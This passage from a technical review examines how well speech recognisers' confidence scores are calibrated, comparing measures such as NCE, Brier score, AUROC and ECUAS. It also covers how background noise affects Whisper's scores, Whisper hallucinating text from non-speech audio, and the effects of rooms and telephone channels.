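The best possible NCE is 1, and there is no lower limit. Scoring every word with the average accuracy gives exactly zero, according to *A Tutorial introduction to the ideas behind Normalized cross-entropy*, from the US standards agency NIST. The constant scorer does this, and its log loss is 0.8 × log2(1/0.8) + 0.2 × log2(1/0.2), or 0.722 bits. The matched scorer's log loss is 0.610 bits, so its NCE is (0.722 − 0.610) / 0.722, or about 0.155.

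| Scorer | ECE | Log loss (bits) | NCE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0.722 | 0 | 0.160 |
| Matched | 0 | 0.610 | 0.155 | 0.138 |
| Inflated | 0.12 | 0.728 | −0.01 | 0.158 |

The definition varies between papers. Ferrer and Ramos use the same name for log loss divided by the baseline, which equals one minus the speech version. Lower is better on their scale, and the matched scorer gets 0.845.

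The inflated scorer does slightly better than the constant scorer on the Brier score but slightly worse on log loss, which penalizes confident errors more heavily. A single wrong word with a score of 1.0 would make log loss infinite, so NIST's software replaces 1.0 with 0.9999999, which still gives a penalty of 23 bits. If six of the 25 wrong clean words had a score of 1.0 instead of 0.95, the matched scorer's NCE would fall from 0.155 to just below zero. The Brier penalty for a word cannot exceed 1. Ferrer and Ramos recommend log loss for high-stakes uses, where a confident error may do great harm.

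Laptev and Ginsburg report that NCE favours overconfident scoring methods when the WER is low. NCE also mixes calibration with discrimination, so a value near zero may mean that the scores carry no information, like the constant scorer's, or that they are informative but too high, like the inflated scorer's.

The Brier score can be split to tell these cases apart. Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, reviews a formula with a long history in weather forecasting:

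Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Uncertainty is the Brier score of the constant baseline, here 0.16. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between each score and the accuracy of the words that received it. Discrimination is the average squared gap between that accuracy and the overall accuracy. The matched and inflated scorers both have a discrimination of 0.0225, since both separate the clean words from the noisy ones. The inflated scorer's miscalibration of 0.0208 cancels nearly all of the benefit of its discrimination.

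Improving calibration alone can make predictions worse. Resin re-examined an image-recognition study that had recommended a correction method because it greatly reduced a form of calibration error. Across seven networks that sorted images into ten categories, the method cut miscalibration to about a seventh of its original value. But it also more than doubled the Brier score and lowered accuracy from 95% to 89%, and the original study had used neither of these measures. With a hundred categories, accuracy fell from 78% to 48%.

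### Measures of ranking

When a program searches recordings for a keyword, only the order of the scores matters. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) measures this order, here by comparing right words with wrong words instead of familiar recordings with unfamiliar ones. It is the share of pairs of one right and one wrong word in which the right word scores higher, with ties counting as half. For the matched scorer, the right word scores higher in about 52% of pairs and ties in 43%, so AUROC is about 0.73. The constant scorer gets 0.5, the same as guessing. The inflated scorer gets the same 0.73 as the matched scorer because it puts the words in the same order. Li and colleagues note that two scorers can have equal areas and different NCE.

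In this example, the scores beat guessing only because they separate noisy recordings from clean ones. Within each condition, every word has the same score and AUROC is 0.5, so a noise meter would do just as well. To find out whether scores identify the misrecognized words in a noisy recording, researchers need to compute AUROC for the noisy recordings alone.

The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the share of wrong words accepted equals the share of right words rejected. Interpolating between the available thresholds gives a rate of about 32% for the matched scorer. The equal error rate describes a single threshold, which may be far from the one an application needs.

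Neither measure reflects how rare errors are. If software flagged every noisy word in the example, it would catch 175 of the 200 errors, but 65% of the flagged words would be correct. *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces* (Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann, 2025) reports this problem in nine speech recognisers. Their AUROC ranged from 0.68 to 0.87, but even with the best threshold for each transcript, which requires knowing the errors in advance, only 41 to 55% of the flagged words were wrong, and the flags caught only 36 to 64% of the errors. In a user study, 36 people corrected transcripts while listening to the audio once. They removed about 47% of the errors without highlighting and 48% with it.

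*Confidence Estimation and Deletion Prediction Using Bidirectional Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018) suggests that area-under-the-curve measures may suit confidence scores better than normalized cross-entropy (NCE). Because errors are rare, researchers can plot the share of flagged words that are wrong against the share of errors caught.

A rejection curve shows the error rate among the remaining words as a system discards those with the lowest scores. With the matched scorer, discarding half the words reduces the error rate from 20% to 5%. With the constant scorer it stays at 20%, because the system can only discard words at random. Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, which is about 0.10 for the matched scorer and 0.20 for the constant one. The inflated scorer has the same area as the matched one, so this measure does not reveal overconfidence either.

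### Testing calibration by condition

A fair test of how acoustic conditions affect calibration changes the condition and keeps the words the same. Huo and colleagues ran Whisper on the same 400 sentences at 29 noise levels, so harder vocabulary could not explain a change in calibration between levels. To test the effect of microphones, Jia and Van hamme used Libri-Adapt, which keeps the transcripts of LibriSpeech's audiobook recordings and varies the sound across six types of microphone and four types of background noise.

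Researchers cannot swap speakers as easily, but they can report results for each speaker or group. In *A Probabilistic Approach to Confidence Estimation and Evaluation*, Gillick, Ito and Young compared each speaker's average confidence with the share of that speaker's words that were recognized correctly. In four collections of speech, the correlation was between 0.82 and 0.89. The scores therefore ranked speakers well, but this does not establish that they were calibrated for each speaker, because adding 0.1 to every score would leave the correlation unchanged.

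Each combination of conditions also needs enough words. With 500 independent words and an accuracy of 65%, the 95% margin of error is about 4 percentage points. With 100 words it is about 9 points, which could hide a substantial calibration error. Small samples also inflate ECE, because random deviations in either direction count as error. If a bin holds 50 words scored 0.65 and their true accuracy is exactly 65%, the measured gap still averages about 0.05. A rare accent may therefore appear to have worse calibration than a common one because fewer people with that accent took part.

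These margins assume that errors on different words are independent, which Gillick and colleagues call "somewhat unrealistic". One cough can spoil three neighbouring words, and an error on one word can cause an error on the next. If the 500 words come in sentences of ten and the correlation within a sentence is 0.2, they provide only as much information as about 180 independent words, and the margin grows from 4 to 7 points. Researchers can allow for this by resampling whole recordings or speakers instead of single words.

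The test data must be separate from the data used to adjust the scores. Gillick and colleagues used three separate sets of recordings to train the recogniser, train the confidence model and test it. Ferrer and Ramos explain that a model's scores on its own training data differ from its scores on new data, so a correction learned from the training scores may not work elsewhere. They add that calibration seems more sensitive than discrimination to differences between the data used for adjustment and the data the system is used on. Good calibration on new recordings from the same quiet room is therefore weak evidence of good calibration in a noisy ward.

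### Deleted words

All these measures cover only the words the recogniser wrote, so Kuhn and colleagues had to leave out 7,489 deleted words. Qiu, He and colleagues (2021) explain in *Multi-Task Learning for End-to-End ASR Word and Utterance Confidence* that averaging word scores estimates the share of written words that are right, which can differ greatly from one minus the WER.

Suppose all 200 errors in the example are substitutions, so the WER is 20%. If the recogniser also missed 100 spoken words, the WER would be 300 errors out of 1,100 spoken words, or 27%, but the ECE, NCE, Brier score and AUROC would stay the same. A recogniser could improve its scores on these four measures by skipping the words it is most likely to get wrong.

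Qiu and colleagues trained a model on three tasks: predicting the probability that each written word is right, the probability that the whole utterance has no errors, and the number of words missing at each point. On voice searches, the typical error in its estimate of an utterance's accuracy fell from 0.226 to 0.213. In one synthesised map query, the recogniser missed a word and then wrongly wrote "absolut". The score for "absolut" was 0.62 when the model was trained only on the word task and 0.24 when it was trained on all three. An utterance score can reflect missing words, because a single missing word makes the whole utterance wrong, but it does not show where they are missing.

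### Labels that may be wrong

The alignment program that counts errors for the WER also determines which words are marked correct. It usually looks for the alignment with the fewest edits, but several may tie. Borgholt, Havtorn and colleagues (2025), in *A Text-To-Text Alignment Algorithm for Better Evaluation of Modern Speech Recognition Systems*, give the example of "some things are worth noting" transcribed as "something worth nothing period". Eleven alignments have the minimum of five errors. In six of them "worth" matches the reference word, and in the other five it counts as a substitution. If the recogniser gave "worth" a confidence score of 0.95, the program's arbitrary choice of alignment would therefore determine whether that score is counted against a correct word or an error. The WER is the same either way, so ordinary evaluations do not reveal the problem. Borgholt and colleagues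 propose an alignment method that also compares the letters within words.

The human transcript used as the reference may also contain errors. Three sets of human transcripts in *Vaani Benchmark V1.0* (2026), a Hindi test collection, differ from one another by 10 to 13% WER. Even a small error rate in the reference can make high confidence scores look miscalibrated. If reference errors cause 3% of the correctly recognized clean words in the example to be counted as wrong, measured accuracy on the clean words falls from 95% to about 92%, and the matched scorer appears overconfident when it is not.

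In *asr_eval*, Sedukhin and Kostin (2026) let annotators list several acceptable transcriptions and mark unclear passages with a symbol that matches any output. However, accepting any output for unclear speech makes the noisiest recordings look easier. Sedukhin and Kostin discourage using the symbol when the words are known, for example because the speaker read from a text or researchers added the noise afterwards. A second advantage of adding noise to known sentences is that the labels do not get worse as the noise increases.

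### Hallucinated output

Recognisers sometimes produce fluent or repetitive text that the recording does not support. *Too Good to Be True* (2026) reports that Whisper models deleted the fewest words in heavy noise but inserted the most. Repeated phrases brought their word accuracy (one minus the WER) as low as −2,061%, or more than 21 errors for every word spoken. A few such outputs can dominate an average, so researchers often remove them. Huo and colleagues excluded obvious hallucinations using signs such as a low average probability or a high estimated chance that the recording contained no speech.

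This filter makes the results more stable but also more favourable. Suppose the recogniser also invented 100 words in the noisy half of the example, each with a score of 0.99. The accuracy of the noisy words would be 54% and the matched scorer's average score on them would be 0.71, so it would be overconfident by about 0.17. With the invented words filtered out, it looks perfectly calibrated. If the product does not apply the same filter, its users will get the overconfident scores.

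Sedukhin and Kostin suggest a compromise for WER, counting any run of more than four inserted words as four. They acknowledge that this suits repeated phrases better than varied invented text, which misleads readers more. For confidence scores, the clearest solution is to report results with and without the hallucinated outputs, and to give the number of such outputs in each condition.

### Should ECE be used at all?

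Ferrer and Ramos argue that calibration measures should play no role in deciding which system is better, because users need scores that lead to good decisions, and proper scoring rules measure this. The constant scorer, for example, is calibrated but useless, and a miscalibrated system may still be useful. They would use calibration measures only during development, to find out whether a correction is worthwhile. Their preferred measure, calibration loss, is how much a proper score improves after adding a correction trained on separate data. Correcting the inflated scorer's 0.99 to 0.95 and its 0.85 to 0.65 would reduce its log loss by 16%.

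Calibration affects whether a voice agent accepts a word or asks the speaker to repeat it. Suppose accepting a wrong word carries a penalty of 1 and asking carries a penalty of 0.25. An agent that treats its scores as accurate probabilities accepts a word if the stated chance of error, one minus the score, is at most 0.25. With the matched scorer, it accepts the clean words, which include 25 errors, and asks about the 500 noisy ones, for a total penalty of 25 + 125 = 150. With either of the other scorers, it accepts everything and the total is 200. If the penalty for asking is only 0.10, the agent also asks about the noisy words when it uses the inflated scorer, which then does as well as the matched one. Whether overconfidence raises the total therefore depends on the penalties.

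Developers rarely know these costs in advance. Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *ECUASn*, propose a family of measures that add up the expected cost over all relevant costs of rejection. The name stands for the expected cost of uncertainty-augmented systems, meaning systems that output an answer with an uncertainty score. The parameter n sets the weights. When there are very many possible answers, as with words, the penalties for an answer with confidence c are:

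| Version | If the answer is right | If the answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| n = 0 | 1 − c | 1 − c + ln(1/(1 − c)) |
| n = 1 | (1 − c)² | 1 + c² |

With n = 1, the average is the error rate plus the Brier score of the confidence. With n = 0, low rejection costs count for more, so confident errors receive much heavier penalties. Estienne and colleagues recommend n = 0 when accepting a wrong answer could have severe consequences.

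| Scorer | Cost if asking costs 0.25 | Cost if asking costs 0.10 | ECUAS, n = 0 | ECUAS, n = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 200 | 100 | 0.522 | 0.360 |
| Matched | 150 | 75 | 0.459 | 0.338 |
| Inflated | 200 | 75 | 0.527 | 0.358 |

The measure includes the recognition errors, so it can be used to compare two recognisers that produce different transcripts. Estienne and colleagues warn that the AUROC, ECE and Brier score of the confidence are unsuitable for this comparison. Each recogniser makes different errors, so comparing their AUROC is like comparing scores from two different datasets.

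They also show that the area under a rejection curve can miss differences in the quality of confidence scores. On trivia questions, they compared two scores for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one from the probability of the answer's tokens and the other from asking the model to state a number. The areas were almost equal, at 0.025 and 0.024. With n = 0, ECUAS was 0.272 for the token probabilities and 0.462 for the stated numbers, which were less well calibrated and worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

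ECUAS assumes that users treat scores as probabilities and minimise their expected cost. Estienne and colleagues accept that it may not suit users who choose a threshold by trial on their own data. Such users could set a threshold of 0.9 for the inflated scorer and get the same decisions as with the matched one. ECUAS also ignores deletions when applied word by word, so for dictation it would make more sense to apply it to whole utterances.

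Defenders of separate calibration measures reply that a proper score does not isolate calibration. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) argues that a complex model can get a low loss through high accuracy rather than good calibration, and that different scoring rules can rank the same models differently, as they do with the constant and inflated scorers. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (2025) tries to connect the two approaches with a calibration measure that gives an upper limit on how much a user could lose by taking the scores at face value rather than applying a correction that preserves their order.

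The reply is strongest when the question is whether noise makes scores less trustworthy. The matched scorer is perfectly calibrated in both conditions, yet its log loss is 0.29 bits on clean words and 0.93 on noisy ones, because it is harder to predict which noisy words are right. Gillick and colleagues noted that it was hard to separate the quality of confidence scores from the recogniser's error rate with their measure, the average log-likelihood. Proper scores and expected cost are therefore better for choosing between scorers on the same recordings. To compare one scorer across noise levels, microphones or speakers, researchers also need the signed gap between average score and accuracy in each condition.

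## Background noise

Noise makes a recogniser less accurate, but its confidence scores become misleading only if they fall more slowly than its accuracy. How far the scores fall depends on which parts of the speech the noise covers and whether the training data included similar noise.

### How noise covers speech

Most noise interferes with speech by energetic masking. When the noise has more energy than the speech in a frequency band, the recording captures little of the speech in that band at that moment. *Auditory information loss in real-world listening environments* (2019) describes this as a loss of the band's capacity to carry information.

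Noise masks weak consonants first, because vowels carry most of the energy in speech. Suppose a nurse says "fifteen" at a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 5 dB, and the final "n" is 10 dB weaker than the rest of the speech. The SNR of the "n" is then −5 dB, so the noise has about three times its power. The vowels may still be clear when the "n", which helps distinguish "fifteen" from "fifty", is lost.

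The average noise level also hides changes over time. Suppose a noise alternates between loud and silent, each for half the time, and has the same average power as the speech, so the overall SNR is 0 dB. During the loud periods the noise has twice the power of the speech and the SNR is −3 dB, but during the silent periods the speech is clean. Steady noise at 0 dB has no such gaps. Listeners can piece speech together from what they hear in the gaps, which researchers call glimpsing. This only helps if the gaps fall on the words that matter. If a listener hears "milligrams" in a gap but noise covers the number before it, the dose is still unknown.

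### Competing voices

Another person's voice can cover speech like any other noise, but it also contains words. If a nurse says "fifteen" while a colleague says "fifty", both words may be clear in the recording and the recogniser may write "fifty". Researchers use the term informational masking for interference that energetic masking, where one sound covers another, cannot explain.

Researchers separate the two effects by comparing voices with similar sounds that contain no intelligible words. *Prediction of speech intelligibility with DNN-based performance measures* (2022) used eight maskers, from steady noise with the spectrum of speech to a single talker. *In Silico Modeling of the RAMPHO Buffer* (Bleeck, 2026) made a similar comparison with wav2vec 2.0, a recogniser that computes letter probabilities every 20 milliseconds. Bleeck mixed an English story with a second man's voice, a scrambled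 version of that voice, or steady noise, and measured the entropy of the letter probabilities.

At 20 dB, where the story was easy to hear, the entropy was about 0.16 bits with the intelligible second voice and 0.11 with either steady noise or the scrambled voice. At 0 dB, the entropy was lower with the intelligible voice (0.67 bits) than with the scrambled one (0.85). Bleeck concludes that a competing voice's words add uncertainty when the voice is quiet, but that its natural dips allow glimpses of the story when it is loud.

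The result comes from one story and one recogniser, and entropy does not measure whether the letters were right. The calculation may also exaggerate the effect of words. Bleeck removed the probability of the "blank", the symbol wav2vec 2.0 uses when it has no new letter to write, and rescaled the remaining probabilities. Pauses in the story therefore counted as much as speech, and during a pause only the second voice could be heard.

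### What better training can remove

When noise completely covers the end of "fifteen", the uncertainty is aleatoric, so better training cannot remove it. *Auditory information loss in real-world listening environments* suggests that no other cue can compensate for some noise, particularly noise that is much louder than the speech or arrives from a wide range of directions.

When the background noise is another voice, more of the uncertainty is epistemic. If the two voices differ, a better-trained model could follow the nurse's voice and ignore the colleague's. But if nothing in the recording or the instructions indicates whose words to transcribe, the uncertainty about the right transcript remains.

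Overconfidence is a fault in the model even when the errors are unavoidable. In extreme noise, a perfect model would still get many words wrong, but it would give those words low confidence scores. Training the model better or adjusting its scores afterwards can therefore improve calibration even when noise makes accurate transcription impossible.

### Whisper's scores from +10 to −18 dB

Huo and colleagues measured how noise affects the calibration of Whisper's medium-sized English model. They filtered white noise to match the average spectrum of 500 utterances, then varied its loudness to match the average loudness pattern of another 500. The noise therefore resembled speech but contained no words. They added it to 400 sentences from a hearing test, in 1 dB steps from +10 to −18 dB. They counted a token as a confident error if it was wrong and had a softmax confidence of at least 0.7.

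The word error rate (WER) began to climb rapidly below 0 dB. The expected calibration error (ECE) stayed fairly stable until somewhere between −5 and −10 dB, then rose sharply. So over several decibels, Whisper made many more errors, but its confidence scores fell roughly to match. In heavier noise, the scores stayed too high. Confident errors made up about 5% of all tokens at levels down to −5 dB, but 22.4% between −15 and −18 dB.

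Normalised cross entropy (NCE) compares the scores with a constant score equal to the average accuracy. It even improved at first, from 0.13 between 5 and 10 dB to 0.22 between −5 and 0 dB, then fell to −0.89 in the heaviest noise. At that level, assuming the average accuracy for every token would have been much better than using the scores.

The scores were well calibrated in moderate noise but not good at finding errors. The equal error rate was already about 25% in the mildest noise, so a threshold that accepted a quarter of the wrong tokens would also have rejected about a quarter of the right ones.

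### Correcting the confident errors

Huo and colleagues then corrected the scores without changing Whisper itself. Their method builds on temperature scaling, which divides the raw scores by a number T before the softmax:

p(token) = exp(score of that token / T) / sum of exp(score / T) over all tokens

In the earlier example, the raw scores for "fifteen", "fifty" and "sixteen" were 6, 5 and 2. With T = 2 they become 3, 2.5 and 1, and the probability of "fifteen" falls from 0.72 to 0.57. "Fifteen" is still the most probable word, so the transcript does not change.

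Applying one temperature to every token would also lower scores that deserve to be high. Huo and colleagues therefore trained a small classifier to estimate the probability that a token is a confident error, and they rescale the token only if this estimate is at least 0.5. A second small network chooses the temperature:

T = 1 + ln(1 + exp(z))

Here z is the network's output for that token. The logarithm is always positive, so T is above 1 and the correction can only lower the top probability. Both networks receive the token, its position, several measures of the decoder's uncertainty and a summary of the first three seconds of the spectrogram. Huo and colleagues trained them on audiobook recordings with the same type of noise, between −18 and −5 dB.

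In that range, the results on the 400 test sentences were:

| Correction | ECE | NCE | Confident errors | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.086 | 0.064 | 11.1% | 28.8% |
| One temperature per noise level | 0.082 | 0.082 | 9.0% | 27.4% |
| Selected tokens, one temperature per utterance | 0.040 | 0.191 | 6.5% | 27.9% |
| Selected tokens, one temperature per token | 0.036 | 0.192 | 6.6% | 27.8% |

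Setting one temperature per noise level barely helped, even though it requires knowing the exact SNR. Most of the gain came from choosing which tokens to correct, since a single temperature per utterance worked almost as well as one per token. On its own, the classifier that chose them found about 70% of the confident errors, but about 70% of the tokens it flagged were not confident errors. The correction brought scores closer to the actual accuracy, but the equal error rate hardly changed, so the scores were little better at separating right tokens from wrong ones.

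The audio, supplied as a spectrogram, contributed little to the correction. The full method reduced ECE by 0.0502, and a version without the spectrogram reduced it by 0.0485. Removing the token's identity had a larger effect, shrinking the reduction to 0.0441. Adding the true SNR as an input brought only small and inconsistent gains. Huo and colleagues suggest that the spectrogram already contains this information, but the decoder's outputs may also reflect much of it.

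The benefit varied greatly with the noise level:

| SNR | ECE before | ECE after | Confident errors before | Confident errors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 10 dB | 0.041 | 0.034 | 5.0% | 3.9% |
| 0 to 5 dB | 0.036 | 0.046 | 5.0% | 3.9% |
| −5 to 0 dB | 0.038 | 0.076 | 5.1% | 3.8% |
| −10 to −5 dB | 0.057 | 0.052 | 8.1% | 5.4% |
| −15 to −10 dB | 0.112 | 0.061 | 12.7% | 7.6% |
| −18 to −15 dB | 0.240 | 0.135 | 22.4% | 10.2% |

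The correction doubled the ECE between −5 and 0 dB, probably because it lowered scores that had been about right. The overall ECE of 0.036 for −18 to −5 dB is lower than the ECE in any of the three bands it covers. This can happen when scores are too low at some noise levels and too high at others, and the errors cancel in the combined data. A user whose noise level stays the same would see an ECE between about 0.05 and 0.13.

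These turning points may not apply to other recognisers or to real noise. Huo and colleagues tested one model with one type of synthetic noise, and averaging the loudness of 500 utterances probably gave it shallower gaps than a real voice has. They made the training and test noise the same way, so they never tested the correction on an unfamiliar sound such as an alarm. They also removed obvious hallucinations before measuring calibration, which leaves out some of the worst errors noise can cause.

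### Comparing recognisers with human listeners

Human listeners can show roughly how much speech information remains in a noisy recording. If people can understand a recording that the recogniser transcribes incorrectly, the information is still there and better training should help.

*Unsupervised Uncertainty Measures of Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-intrusive Speech Intelligibility Prediction* (Tu, Ma and Barker, 2022) compared recognisers' confidence with what people understood. Listeners heard six-word commands in steady noise and had to identify a colour, a letter and a digit. The researchers took a recogniser trained on audiobooks and made four ensembles of six models, each with different further training. Using recordings below 0 dB, they correlated each ensemble's confidence with the share of words that listeners got right.

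| Further training | WER | Correlation of confidence with listeners | Correlation of accuracy with listeners |
|---|---|---|---|
| More audiobooks | 49.1% | 0.762 | 0.607 |
| Clean commands | 32.9% | 0.521 | 0.825 |
| Commands with other noise | 21.0% | 0.925 | 0.901 |
| Commands with the test noise | 17.0% | 0.937 | 0.844 |

The models trained on clean commands tended to fail where people failed, with a correlation of 0.825, but their confidence followed human understanding much less closely. Compared with training on audiobooks alone, training on clean commands reduced errors but made confidence a worse guide to what people could hear. This may be because the models learned to give a small set of words high probabilities even when the sound was unclear.

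Training on noisy speech removed most of this problem, even when the training noise differed from the test noise. The ensemble trained on other noise reached 0.925, almost as high as the one trained on the test noise. This suggests that low confidence from a recogniser that was not trained on noise may reflect either inaudible words or an unfamiliar sound. The confidence of a recogniser trained on noisy speech depends more on what is audible, so low confidence is a better reason to ask the speaker to repeat.

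Tu and colleagues fitted a curve from confidence to human accuracy before calculating the correlations, so the correlations do not show that the scores were calibrated. They also averaged the listeners' results over ten recordings at the same noise level. Any measure that falls steadily as noise rises would do well on this test. An established formula that compares the noisy recording with the clean original, without recognising any words, reached a correlation of 0.928.

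A second, harder experiment used sentences in simulated noisy rooms, processed by hearing aids and played to people with hearing loss. The recognizer's confidence correlated with their understanding at 0.767, or 0.729 when the test included new listeners or hearing aids. The standard method for this task reached 0.621 and 0.529. Confidence was therefore a useful indicator of audibility in more realistic conditions, but far from a direct measurement.

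### Text where nobody speaks

If a recording contains only noise or silence, the correct transcript is empty. A listener can usually tell this at once, so there is little aleatoric uncertainty. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2025) reports that Whisper large-v3 still produced text for 40.3% of 301,317 files without speech. "Thank you" and "thanks for watching" made up 35% of these outputs. The paper links these phrases to Whisper's training on video transcripts. A stray "thank you" would look normal in the transcript of a medical consultation.

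Whisper could write different text for the same sound, or none, depending on how long the sound lasted. When researchers cut or repeated 200 sounds to fixed lengths, Whisper wrote text for 52% of the one-second versions, 12% of the ten-second versions and 62% of the thirty-second versions.

Whisper has a built-in check for this problem. Besides ordinary words, its decoder computes a probability for a special token that means "no speech". Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, explain that the software discards a segment only if it meets two conditions:

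- the no-speech probability is above 0.6
- the average log-probability of the tokens is below −1

A fluent invented sentence can have a high average log-probability, meaning high confidence in the words, and the software then keeps it even if the no-speech probability is 0.9. Aparin and colleagues also found that the no-speech probability is often low for hallucinated text.

Published hallucination rates depend heavily on how researchers apply these checks. Three studies ran large-v3 on UrbanSound8K, a collection of 8,732 short city recordings:

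- Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025), in *Calm-Whisper*, counted any output at all and reported 99.97%.
- Aparin and colleagues applied both thresholds and found about 96%.
- Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, discarded output based on the no-speech threshold alone and found 76%.

Some of the text a recognizer produces from background noise may not be hallucinated. *The Null Token Knows* (Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues, 2026) excluded recordings of children playing and street music because they may contain words. The measured hallucination rate also depends on whether punctuation counts. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026), large-v3 wrote words for 61.9% of 42 recordings of quiet room noise, but at least a punctuation mark for all of them.

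How often users encounter hallucinations depends on how much non-speech audio reaches the recogniser. Zolkepli searched existing collections for clips where large-v3 either produced long repetitions or transcribed words when a separate detector found no speech. The search flagged 54.7% of clips from AudioSet, which contains unedited sound from online videos, but only 0.41% from GigaSpeech, whose podcasts and videos are cut to the spoken parts. According to *HALAS* (2026), most tests of methods for detecting hallucinations have used non-speech or artificially corrupted recordings. The paper introduces a collection of human-labelled hallucinations that seven recognisers produced on real company earnings calls.

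The recogniser's design also matters. Borodin and colleagues tested fifteen recognisers on 630 clips of silence, noise and music. The eight encoder-decoder models, including six versions of Whisper, wrote words for 74 to 99.7% of the clips. The other seven, which can output a "blank" for each short stretch of sound, wrote words for 2 to 61%. On noise, they usually wrote a short fragment, which a reader is more likely to notice as an error than a fluent sentence.

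### Reducing hallucinations without deleting speech

Whisper's internal activity contains more information about the absence of speech than its standard output rule uses. Borodin and colleagues compared several detectors for Whisper's small model, allowing each to reject at most 10% of real speech clips. Without a detector, the model produced words for 96.2% of the non-speech clips. A threshold on the no-speech probability alone reduced this to 4.3%, and a classifier that used the decoder's internal activity reduced it to zero. These figures are probably optimistic because the researchers chose the thresholds on the same clips they used for testing.

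Lowering the threshold helps some models more than others. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala found that lowering it from 0.6 to 0.4 cut the medium model's average hallucination rate from 29.5% to 13.1%, but raised the share of audiobook clips wrongly rejected from 0.14% to 0.80%. For large-v3, lowering it to 0.5 left the hallucination rate at 46%.

Other researchers changed the network itself:

| Change | Study | Non-speech clips with text | Cost to real speech |
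|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain three of the decoder's 20 attention heads | Wang and colleagues | 99.97% to 15.5% | WER on clean audiobooks from 2.12% to 2.19% |
| Adjust the encoder's activity | Aparin and colleagues | 86.9% to 27.3% | WER on clean audiobooks from 2.1% to 3.7%; character errors on one Chinese test from 9% to 60% |
| Remove a pattern from the decoder's activity | Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | 47.2% to 4.1% | WER on clean audiobooks from 4.1% to 6.2% |
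| Train on non-speech and on synthesised recordings of common hallucinations | Zolkepli | 61.9% to 2.4% | WER on clean audiobooks from 3.5% to 4.1%; character errors across 58 languages from 30.5% to 39.8% |
| Retrain the score for ending the transcript | Borodin and colleagues | 91.7% to 3.3% | 8% of clean speech clips silenced, and far more in noise |

The last row is for Whisper's small model and the others are for large-v3. The test sounds and counting rules also differ, so the table can't be used to rank the methods.

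Training on noise alone can teach a model to write nothing at all. When Wang and colleagues retrained the whole decoder this way, hallucinations fell to 0.01%, but the WER on audiobooks rose to 100%. Zolkepli found a milder form of the problem in a Malay version of Whisper whose training had included non-speech audio. It wrote words for only 9.3% of non-speech sounds, compared with 89.9% for large-v3, but it also recovered only 41% of short phrases in synthesised speech, compared with 70% for large-v3.

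Zolkepli therefore collected phrases that Whisper often invents, such as "thank you for watching", and synthesised recordings of them. The training data then paired noise with empty transcripts and these recordings with the correct text. The best resulting model wrote fewer invented words and recovered more of the test phrases, 82.7% instead of 69.8%. The training and test recordings of these phrases were both synthetic, so some of the gain may reflect familiarity with the synthetic voices. The fall to 2.4% in the table is based on only 42 recordings of room noise, one of which still failed.

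Tests on clean audiobooks can greatly understate how often a model returns nothing for speech. With the retrained ending score, Borodin and colleagues' model returned nothing for 8.0% of clean speech clips, but for 42.7% of clips with loud noise and 38.7% with accented speech. Some loss in heavy noise is hard to avoid, because faint speech under noise resembles noise alone. Accented speech can be clearly audible, so those failures point to a weakness in the model or its training.

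Whether such a change is worthwhile depends on how harmful each kind of error is. The original model invented 32.5 words per minute of non-speech and deleted 1.6 words per minute of speech. After retraining, it invented 4.3 and deleted 33.0. If a deleted word is half as harmful as an invented one, retraining reduces the weighted total from 33.3 to 20.8. If a deleted word is twice as harmful, the total rises from 35.7 to 70.4. The original model might be safer for a nurse's dictation, where a missing "not" can reverse an instruction.

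A voice activity detector, a separate model that finds the stretches containing speech, often gives a better balance between preventing hallucinations and keeping real speech. Barański and colleagues added non-speech sounds before and after short spoken recordings, which raised Whisper's word error rate to 104.8%. Removing the non-speech parts with the Silero detector lowered it to 8.0%. Deleting repeated text and any phrases on a list of common hallucinations instead lowered it to 17.1%, and combining the two methods lowered it to 6.5%. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala found that a version of Whisper with a detector rejected no audiobook clips and had an average hallucination rate of 5.2%, close to the 4.1% of their own method.

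Detectors and phrase lists make mistakes too. Wang and colleagues report that one version of Silero classified only 61% of clips correctly in a collection of environmental sounds. Barański and colleagues left "thank you", the most common hallucination, off their deletion list because people say it so often. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala suggest keeping doubtful segments and marking them for a second transcription or human review, instead of deleting them without notice.

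## Microphones, telephone lines, codecs and rooms

Noise adds other sounds to a recording. The channel, meaning everything the sound passes through between the speaker's mouth and the model, changes the speech itself. A room blurs it, a telephone line cuts off its high frequencies, and a bad connection deletes short pieces of it. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) does not measure these changes. A telephone line with no hiss can still make "s" and "f" sound alike.

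For a microphone across the room, Saini, Bezzam and colleagues (2026), in *FFASR*, write the difference as a formula:

recording = speech convolved with its room response + noises convolved with theirs + the microphone's own noise

The room response is what the microphone would record after one sharp click, including the echoes. Convolution replaces every instant of the speech with a scaled copy of that response and adds up the copies. If the speaker talks louder, the speech gets louder relative to the noise, but its echoes get louder by the same amount as the speech.

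| Part of the channel | Effect on the signal |
|---|---|
| Reverberation | Echoes of each sound overlap the sounds that follow |
| Distance | The direct sound gets weaker relative to the echoes and the noise |
| Band-limiting | Frequencies outside a fixed range disappear |
| Compression | A codec, which shrinks audio for storage or transmission, keeps an approximation and discards detail |
| Clipping | Peaks above the equipment's limit become flat, which adds frequencies the speaker did not produce |
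| Packet loss | Short stretches go missing, and software often fills the gaps with a guess |

### Rooms

Engineers describe reverberation by the time an echo takes to fall by 60 dB. In a room where that takes 0.6 seconds, the echo falls by 10 dB in a tenth of a second. In the earlier example, the final "n" of the nurse's "fifteen" was 10 dB weaker than the rest of the speech. A tenth of a second after the vowel before it ends, the vowel's echo in this room is still about as loud as the "n".

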